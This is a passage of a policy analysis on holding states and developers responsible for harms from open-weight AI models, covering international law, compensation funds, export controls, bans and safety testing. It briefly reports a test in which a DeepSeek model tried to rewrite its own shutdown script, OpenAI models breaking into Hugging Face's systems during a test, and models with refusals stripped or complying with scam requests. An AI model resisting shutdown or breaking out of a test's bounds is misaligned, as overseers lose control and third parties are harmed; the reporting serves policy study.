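The gang in country C deployed the model itself and did not sell a product containing it. The gang has no supplier to question, no bill of materials and no terms of service to break. The host in country B can delete the uploader's file, but the gang's copy will keep working. Disclosure rules and contract terms bind companies that intend to obey the law, so they do not help find or stop this gang.

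The victims might still get their money back from their banks. Since October 2024, British banks have usually had to reimburse people tricked into sending money to fraudsters by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost. Nobody has to identify the fraudsters or prove that they used AI. If country D had the same rule and the gang used accounts there, most of the victims could recover their savings, but neither the gang nor the developer would have been held responsible.

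## Holding the developer's home state responsible

Country D's government can also take up the victims' case with the government of country A, where the developer is based. Country A's immunity in foreign courts does not block a claim between states under international law. Country D could argue that the developer's conduct counts as country A's own. It could also argue that country A breached its separate duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory.

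Under either argument, country D must show that country A broke an international obligation. This is hard to show for ordinary fraud, because no treaty forbids publishing a model's weights, and private fraudsters break national laws rather than obligations between states. But a state that used a model to shut down another country's hospitals would almost certainly break international law.

### When a state answers for private conduct

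In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, published its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for the conduct of:

- its organs, such as ministries, the army and the police
- people or companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison
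- private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control

A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. A state-owned laboratory that trains a chat model, for example, does the same work as a private one and exercises no governmental authority.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, set the standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' attacks on civilians, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations that included those attacks. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming the rebels.

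The Court kept this test in 2007, in a case about the genocide at Srebrenica, although a UN criminal tribunal had preferred a looser one. It found that Serbia was not responsible for the killings but had breached its duty to prevent genocide, since it had influence over the killers and knew of the danger. A state can therefore be held responsible for failing to prevent a crime even if it is not responsible for the crime itself.

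### The duty to prevent harm from a state's territory

In *Trail Smelter*, the best-known case on cross-border harm, fumes from a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in decisions of 1938 and 1941 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 and ordered controls on the smelter. It held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

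*Corfu Channel* (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never learned who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that controlling a territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there. But because a victim state often cannot collect evidence inside another country, the Court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that evidence leaves no reasonable doubt.

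The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm set out procedures for applying the principle. A state should require permission for hazardous activities, have the risk assessed first, and notify and consult the countries likely to be harmed. A state that makes a reasonable effort to prevent harm has met its duty, even if harm occurs.

### Releases a state allowed, encouraged or directed

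| What country A did | Is the release its own act? | Did it fail to prevent harm? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed a private release | No | Possibly, if it knew of a serious danger and could have acted | Test results, foreign warnings, a legal power to stop the release |
| Funded or encouraged it | Not for that reason alone | Possibly, and its knowledge and influence are easier to prove | Grants, subsidised computing, policies that reward publication |
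| Directed it | Yes | Probably, if it ordered no precautions against a known danger | Orders about this model, officials' messages setting its date or contents |

The gang's fraud would count as country A's act only if country A instructed or controlled the gang. Ordering the release would not be enough. But if country A's officials told the developer to plant a backdoor and then used it to enter country D's ministries, both the planting and the intrusion would be country A's acts.

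Intelligence agencies often allege much less than state direction. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that in September three American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness would not make the copying China's own act, but it would matter under the duty to prevent harm, if China had such a duty in this case.

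An approval shows that officials knew about a release and could have refused it, although approving a release is not the same as directing it. In October 2026, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a new registration process and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company had confirmed this. If a registered model later caused serious harm abroad, its registration file might show what its developer had told officials about its dangers.

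### Whether publishing weights counts

The smelter's fumes drifted across the border on their own, whereas the chat model in the hypothetical case harmed nobody until a stranger removed its refusals and a gang in country C ran it. An exported rifle is a closer comparison. Treaties restrict some arms transfers, but a state does not generally owe compensation for every crime committed with a rifle that one of its companies sold abroad.

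Country D could reply that the risky activity is the publication in country A, which no other government had the chance to stop. This argument is fairly good in principle, but the Commission's articles on prevention cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", which excludes emptied bank accounts. Country D would have to rely on the broader principle in *Corfu Channel*, and its case would be much stronger if the model could attack power stations by itself than if it could only write convincing messages.

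Country D has a better due diligence claim against country C, where the gang works. If country D told country C's police where the computers were and they did nothing, their inaction would resemble Albania's silence about the mines.

South Korea could likewise send China the evidence about the suspected bank hacker in Guangdong and ask for an investigation. If the hacker was there, China's duty would come from the hacker's presence, not from DeepSeek's decision to publish weights. The hacker probably used DeepSeek through a reseller, so the model may also have been running on servers in China. After a detailed official request, the Chinese foreign ministry could no longer say it was unfamiliar with the case.

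### Reasonable care before release

A careful home state would at least make sure that someone tests a powerful model before release, in the form that people will download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the research organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Tests of the company's online service would have understated the risk from a downloaded copy.

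On 3 December 2026, about a week after that result, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as an online service and for releasing its weights openly. A state could make such a rule mandatory. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which developers must show that wider access to a model is safe before they allow it.

Few developers test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four of the evaluation practices it checked, and most followed none. A home state that relies on voluntary testing therefore has reason to know that many developers don't test this way.

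Chinese officials had time to test the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and delay the release of its weights. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Zhipu released the model on 14 August and the weights two weeks later. Anthropic, a competitor, later ran such a test. It recorded working attacks in 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts on one hacking benchmark, compared with 56 of 410 for its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release.

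The home state cannot recall a model once copies have spread widely, but this doesn't excuse carelessness before the release. The state can still publish warnings, share test results and help foreign police, much as Albania could have warned British ships in the Corfu Channel without removing the mines.

Existing copies matter more when a developer releases its next model. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds little risk. DeepSeek's policy compares each model being considered for release with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but if every developer is allowed to match the most dangerous model available and go slightly further, the accepted level of danger will keep rising. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on dangerous abilities.

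### The disputed duty in cyberspace

The UN expert group that called in 2015 for states to substantiate their accusations also agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Its members came from 20 countries, including China and the United States. A later UN group said in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps once it knows of such an act, but need not monitor everything on its networks. Since the norm concerns wrongful acts under international law, it may not cover private fraud.

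France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands consider due diligence in cyberspace a legal duty. Britain, Israel and New Zealand say that state practice has not yet established such a rule. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support even a general duty of due diligence. However, the United States in *Trail Smelter* and Britain in *Corfu Channel* had each won a ruling that held another state responsible for harm arising from its territory.

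Opponents of a due diligence duty worry that it would require governments to monitor private networks, or would make poor countries liable for attacks they lack the skill to stop. Supporters answer that the duty depends on what a state knows and can do. That answer seems persuasive for a wealthy state with a few large AI developers, which would only have to watch a handful of releases a year. But a new customary rule does not bind a state merely because it would be reasonable, and almost no state has publicly applied due diligence to model weights.

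After British officials described China as a major cyber threat, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity and called for new rules on AI-related risks under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Such rules could settle whether the duty covers published weights, but negotiating them would probably take years.

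### China's policy on open models

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading that statement as China's whole policy, because Xi also called for security and control. China's main regulation on generative AI similarly places "equal emphasis on development and security". The commerce ministry repeated the phrase in October when it objected to the American ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

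Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials evidently did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The power to stop a release is important evidence for a due diligence claim. But the lack of a ban does not show that officials examined any particular model and knew what it could do.

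Draft export controls from 16 October give better evidence of what Chinese officials foresee. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the commerce ministry wants to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry warned that the malicious-code technology could endanger national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained it. A foreign government could cite this warning to China after an attack.

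The same draft is lenient towards open models. Companies that publish restricted AI technology would automatically receive licences, and technology that is already public, probably including GLM-5.3, would be exempt. Officials would learn what is leaving the country, but without a safety test, automatic licensing would be weak evidence of care. Comments on the draft were due by 15 November. Separately, companies have had to register since October before exporting any listed technology.

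Some scholars have proposed stricter rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by the Chinese law professor Chen Bing. Developers would file ordinary open models with a regulator, advanced models would need a security assessment, and those central to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

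The US House committees that investigated Chinese models see a more deliberate plan. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and the state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that help developers bear heavy losses.

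This is good evidence that Beijing encourages companies to publish their models, but not that it directs them to. Cheung and Wang agree that Beijing's support is calculated, partly because published models help Chinese chipmakers improve their products. But they also quote a Zhipu manager who said the company changed its approach after seeing the success of DeepSeek's R1. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld one of its strongest Qwen models. These differences would be surprising if Beijing were ordering companies to publish. On the public evidence, most Chinese releases belong in the second row of the table above.

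### American and European models

The same tests apply if Meta's Llama helps a gang rob people in Brazil. In 2024 the US government found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead, according to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group. That the government considered the question is some evidence of care, but its decision concerned much weaker models. By August 2026 it had a voluntary safety review for new models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the review apparently left out open models, including Meta's.

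The United States also encourages open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote the use of American open models, and the House committees want the country to build an alternative to China's. If encouragement alone made a state responsible, the United States would have to accept the same responsibility for its own developers.

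France, where Mistral is based, has publicly accepted that due diligence is a duty, so it would find this harder to deny. In its defence, it could point to the EU's AI Act, which requires tests of the most powerful models before release, but a victim state would then ask whether anyone had enforced the Act. Switzerland has a closer connection to Apertus, an open model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. If those institutions count as organs of the state, the release was Switzerland's own act, though country D would still have to show that Switzerland broke an obligation.

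### What an injured state can do

A government can protest, ask for an investigation or request evidence without proving anything. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. Sanctions and trade restrictions are often lawful as well.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty that gives the other country's airlines landing rights. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, they are lawful only as a response to another state's breach. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must stop when the other state complies. If country A's only fault was failing to test a model, country D's response should be proportionate to that failure, not to everything the gang stole.

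If Country D takes countermeasures against the wrong state, its own act is illegal, even if the mistake was honest. There is no agreed standard of proof. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2016 that states need not be absolutely certain but must act reasonably on the information they have. For the Korean bank attacks, the published evidence would support asking China for help but not taking countermeasures, because none of it connects the attacker to the Chinese state.

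A state's view of due diligence also limits its options. The United States could hardly take countermeasures against China for neglecting a duty that the United States says does not exist. It would have to show that China directed the harm or broke some other rule.

Country D could also bring a claim for compensation, but the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have consented. China, the United States, France and South Korea do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction. If country D sues on behalf of its citizens, those citizens must normally have tried country A's courts first, although people with no real connection to country A may be exempt. Even if country D wins, it may be paid late or not at all. The United States refused to accept the *Nicaragua* judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for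 compensation in 1991. Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* award until 1992.

### Paying victims from a common fund

States have sometimes agreed in advance to pay for harm without proof of fault. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if a private company built it. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. The satellite had one known launching state, whereas an AI model may have passed between many people in many countries.

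*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers whether the rules for nuclear accidents could work for AI. The Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable, whoever was at fault, so victims know whom to claim from. Compensation comes in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its home state and €300 million from the member states together. Tran also looks at the international schemes that compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines without requiring them to prove fault.

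Such a fund would spare country D's victims from identifying the model, suing the developer or accusing country A. But Tran admits serious obstacles:

- States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.
- A nuclear plant has one operator with large resources, while responsibility for an AI system may be spread among developers, modifiers and small businesses that could not afford to pay.
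- Public money might cover the losses of private companies that keep their profits, which could also make them less careful.
- Poor countries might be unable to fund their share, and rivalry between the United States and China could prevent an agreement. China stayed outside both main nuclear liability systems.

Tran therefore does not propose a specific fund. Naming a single liable party seems especially unpromising for open models, because the original developer cannot supervise every copy the way an operator supervises a reactor.

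The international fund for oil spills from tankers avoids part of this problem. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into it, and it can compensate victims even if nobody identifies the ship, as long as the oil came from a tanker. An AI fund could similarly collect a levy from large cloud companies and AI developers in its member countries, whether or not a foreign developer cooperated.

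But a fraud victim may be unable to show that AI wrote the messages, whereas oil on a beach is visible. Claims for ordinary fraud could also exhaust the money quickly. A fund of €1.5 billion, as large as the three nuclear layers combined, would be empty after paying €5,000 each to 300,000 people. A narrower fund for attacks on hospitals, power grids and water systems would be easier to finance, and investigators would usually have more evidence that a model was involved.

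## Deterring harmful releases and misuse

A compensation fund would help victims but do little to deter attacks. A government can try to deter them by threatening to punish whoever is responsible (deterrence by punishment) or by making attacks more likely to fail (deterrence by denial).

Country D has three parties to deter, and they want different things. The gang wants money and fears prison. The developer wants customers and needs computer chips. Country A's government wants trade and influence, and it can retaliate if country D punishes one of its companies.

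### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an attack would bring in $100,000 and the attacker has a 2% chance of being identified and reached. If the attacker cares only about money, a threat works only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

0.02 × penalty > $100,000

penalty > $100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5 million

Few criminals have $5 million to lose, so courts rely on prison. Catching more attackers would also help, since a $1 million penalty would be enough if the chance of being caught were 10%. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that criminals respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. For hackers abroad, that likelihood may be even lower than 2%, judging by how rarely investigators have identified those who attack South Korean financial firms.

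Punishing the wrong people also weakens deterrence. If someone has a 2% chance of being punished if they attack and a 1% chance if they don't, attacking adds only one percentage point of risk. To deter an attack that would gain them $100,000, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million.

Defences reduce the attacker's expected gain instead. An attack is worth trying if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt + expected penalty

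If better security cuts the chance of success to 1%, the expected gain is $1,000, so an attempt that costs $2,000 loses money even if nobody identifies the attacker. But AI is making attempts cheaper. If the attacker's only cost were the $1.19 per attempt that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance of success would have to fall below about one in 84,000 for an attempt to lose money. Real attackers also have to pay for servers and launder the money, but defenders can no longer count on the cost of skilled labour to protect them.

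Governments have several ways to deter misuse or harmful releases, besides the damages that victims may win in court:

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | What the government must establish | What it leaves untouched once people have copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges and sanctions on attackers | Attackers who travel or hold money abroad | Who carried out the attack | Everyone else who uses the model |
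| US Entity List | The developer, through its American suppliers | Specific facts suggesting a threat to US security or foreign policy | Models the developer has already published |
| Chip export controls | Developers that need advanced chips | Who is really buying or renting the chips | Trained models, which take far less computing power to run than to train |
| Procurement ban | Companies that sell to the government | Which model a product contains | Use outside government |
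| Removal from hosting sites | Hosts, uploaders and casual users | That a file is the banned model or a version of it | Private copies and foreign sites |
| Mandatory testing | Developers before release, or companies before commercial use | What the model can do | Models already released without a test |

Only charges and sanctions against attackers require a government to find out who committed a particular attack.

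### What indictments and sanctions have changed

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. None has stood trial. In September 2015, after reports that the United States was preparing sanctions, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply. The decline began in mid-2014, soon after the indictment but more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed. The improvement did not last, and by late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

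North Korea had less trade to lose, and its hacking continued after American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry in 2018. In 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

An indictment can still make travel risky for a hacker. In July 2025, Italian police at a Milan airport arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of hacking for Chinese state security. Anyone facing similar charges now has a reason to stay in China, which is a real restriction but one many people can tolerate.

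Sanctions can reduce a criminal's income because victims may no longer be allowed to pay. After the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian ransomware group Evil Corp in 2019, people connected with it switched to other groups' ransomware, which made it harder for victims to know whom they were paying. The sanctions evidently mattered to the criminals, but also gave them a reason to make attribution harder.

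Taking away a group's tools may work better. In February 2024, British, American and other police seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73% over the next few months. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments worldwide fell by about 35% that year. But LockBit had a new site within days and later released new versions of its software. Police have even less to seize if a gang runs an open model on its own computers.

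Nobody can count the attacks that indictments and sanctions have prevented. The best argument that they work is China's behaviour after 2014, when the United States asked a government with much to lose to stop one specific practice.

### The Entity List and Zhipu

The Entity List contains foreign organisations that the US Commerce Department considers a threat. American suppliers need a licence to sell to them, and these licences are hard to get (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The list does not ban Americans from using a listed company's products.

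Commerce added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, alleging that its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Americans also kept using Zhipu's models. GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in June, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after two OpenAI models broke into its systems during a test.

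The listing did not stop Zhipu from building powerful models or Americans from using them. It may still have slowed Zhipu down, since the company might have built stronger models with unrestricted access to American chips.

Zhipu's case is a poor test of whether a threatened listing could deter a dangerous release, because such a threat can work only if the penalty depends on the developer's decision to publish. Commerce listed Zhipu over its alleged military links and never offered to remove it in return for better safety testing. By the time Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it was already subject to the listing's restrictions and had little more to lose.

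In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic had an incentive to comply, and it could do so because it still controlled the weights.

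DeepSeek was not on the list as of June 2026. Stan relays a Reuters report that in 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, so China's ability to retaliate had deterred the United States, at least for a time.

The US Treasury could impose harsher sanctions by freezing a company's assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it. However, the law behind most such sanctions does not let the president restrict the import of "information or informational materials". Whether published weights fall under that exception is unsettled.

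### Controlling chips and rented computers

American export rules generally exempt publicly available technology and software, so an American developer does not normally need a licence to publish its model's weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them.

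Chinese developers could get around the chip controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued a rule to stop this. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reports that it is an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has considered public comments. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the rule also requires licences for five countries from which chips are likely to be diverted to China. A week after issuing the rule, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

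Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

Rhodium compared strict enforcement with a more permissive approach in which Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

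| Growth of China's own chip production | Permissive approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 times | 17 times |
| Fast | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would therefore make a large difference if China struggles to produce its own chips and a fairly small one if it succeeds. Even a 17-fold gap would not prevent misuse of existing models. A company that trains fewer or weaker models isn't necessarily more careful about releasing them.

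### Penalties for copying American models

American complaints about Chinese developers often concern distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of using it to copy American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests since late 2024, many sent through resellers that hid the customer's identity.

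The three immediate actions in the advisory are all denial measures for American AI companies, which should detect suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers those accounts get, and share information with each other. The following month, Anthropic described its own defences, including closing accounts and restricting access to its models' reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said these defences had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

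Others want penalties as well. The House committees' November report includes recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a pending House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and wants the labs involved added to the Entity List. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July, partly because of distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals fell behind.

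A penalty would need more careful evidence than the advisory offers. The three agencies say DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Neither point disproves the broader accusation, but a company facing sanctions would raise both.

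Penalties for distillation would also do little to discourage careless releases. They would not apply to a developer that trained a dangerous model entirely on its own data, but would apply to one that copied an American model and released a harmless result. They might help indirectly if developers rely on copying to produce powerful open models so soon after the closed ones.

### Government purchasing

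A government can refuse to buy products that contain certain models. The Department of Homeland Security has banned DeepSeek technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems. Zhou describes two proposals that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop the federal government from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. The Senate's version of the defence bill would ban models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, at the Department of Defense.

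The Senate proposal also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. The NVIDIA models built on Alibaba's Qwen weights would probably count, even though NVIDIA is American. Officials would have to identify such models from suppliers' records or lineage tests, both of which are less reliable for distilled models than for lightly modified ones. They would also have to decide how much derivation is "substantial".

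Such a ban can protect government systems from a planted flaw. It mainly deters American contractors, who would lose sales, and Zhou thinks they may rely less on Chinese models as a result. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away loses no direct income when an American agency stops using them, though it may lose influence and future customers.

### The dispute over bans and testing

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open models. In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested restricting them in retaliation for distillation. Tech Policy Press describes a successful campaign against the idea, led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Supporters of open models argue that they increase competition and let small companies adapt AI to their own needs. A ban could also deprive defenders of useful models such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used after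 the break-in. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because more open models mean more demand for its chips. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out that an industry letter of 27 July defended open models without mentioning China.

The House committees consider Chinese models a security risk but would bar them only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so other private use would still be allowed. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to ignore security to save money. If he is right, a cheap American alternative may persuade companies to give up Chinese models, which warnings have not done. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to support such an alternative, according to The Jerusalem Post's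 *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

A ban is also unlikely to work. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by Tech Policy Press, argues that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. In a small-scale example from August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users' copies remained available there. The developer of ARTEX also withdrew the tool after the Korean bank attacks, but its use continued.

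Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks enforcement is more practical than Peng suggests. People would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service like Amazon's, and American law can reach both. MacCarthy compares this with gun control, which doesn't disarm every criminal but still improves public safety.

The comparison has limits, because someone has to make and smuggle a gun, while a model can be copied for almost nothing. Users can also download models from foreign sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. But large models are hard to run at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Many criminals would have to rent servers, so rules for cloud companies could be more effective than removing download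 pages. MacCarthy accepts that servers outside the United States remain a problem and that solving it would take cooperation with China.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, opposes banning models on the basis of nationality. Instead, every powerful model, open or closed, American or Chinese, would have to pass a safety test, and the government would ban those that failed. Unlike restrictions that apply to every Chinese developer regardless of conduct, a test gives developers a reason to be careful, because careful developers are more likely to pass.

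Critics object that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that users can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it, and that nobody considers this a reason to omit them. This answers only part of the objection, since the company behind a closed model can notice the fine-tuning and close the account. Tests of open models should therefore focus on what the models can do after someone has removed their refusals.

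CNAS, a Washington think tank, also wants systematic testing, and cites evidence that ordinary refusals also differ between models from different countries. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Unlike MacCarthy, CNAS also wants the United States to weaken China's AI developers directly, which could make it harder to get China's help with dangerous models.

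Access to the American market would be the main reward for passing the tests. That could persuade Moonshot or Alibaba, which want paying customers abroad, to submit their models, but it would not persuade an anonymous uploader. Congress could also require American companies to use only tested models, which would enforce the rule even if the developer ignored it.

The state of American policy in early December 2026 was as follows:

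| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian IT systems | Adopted in October |
| Rule against renting advanced American chips to Chinese AI developers | Issued on 16 November |
| Ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Set to join the defence bill, not yet law |
| Defense Department ban on ten Chinese developers' models | In the Senate's version of the defence bill, not yet law |
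| Government-wide ban on models from "foreign entities of concern" | Introduced in the House in October |
| Penalties for distillation | Proposed; no Entity List action on these grounds by mid-October |
| Safety testing of open models | Not required; the voluntary review apparently leaves them out |

The adopted measures limit what the government uses and what Chinese developers can buy or rent. They apply in the same way whether or not a developer tested a model before publishing it.

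### China's own reasons to hold back

China may restrict its best models for its own reasons. In June and early July 2026, its commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites three people familiar with the meetings. Two said the meetings covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

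The officials were worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and they increasingly saw advanced AI as a national asset to protect. One source said they also discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal AI technology. Protecting foreign bank customers was not among their reported motives.

China also has reason to fear its own open models, because criminals can use them against Chinese companies. The attacker in the Korean bank case may have attacked a Chinese payment platform too. The commerce ministry's draft export controls from October are partly meant to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

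So far these worries have not stopped major releases. Zhipu, which had attended the summer meetings, published the weights of GLM-5.3 about seven weeks after Reuters reported on the meetings. The October draft would also make it easy to get licences for open-source exports. But analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warn that the rules may soon change as Chinese models catch up with the best American ones. Publishing a model helps a company that is behind win users, but a company with one of the world's best models gives up more, because rivals can copy it and customers can run it without paying.

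Self-interest may therefore do more than foreign pressure to keep the strongest Chinese models closed. But it would probably not stop Chinese companies from publishing weaker models that are still good enough for fraud, and it might not last if American companies began releasing equally strong open models.

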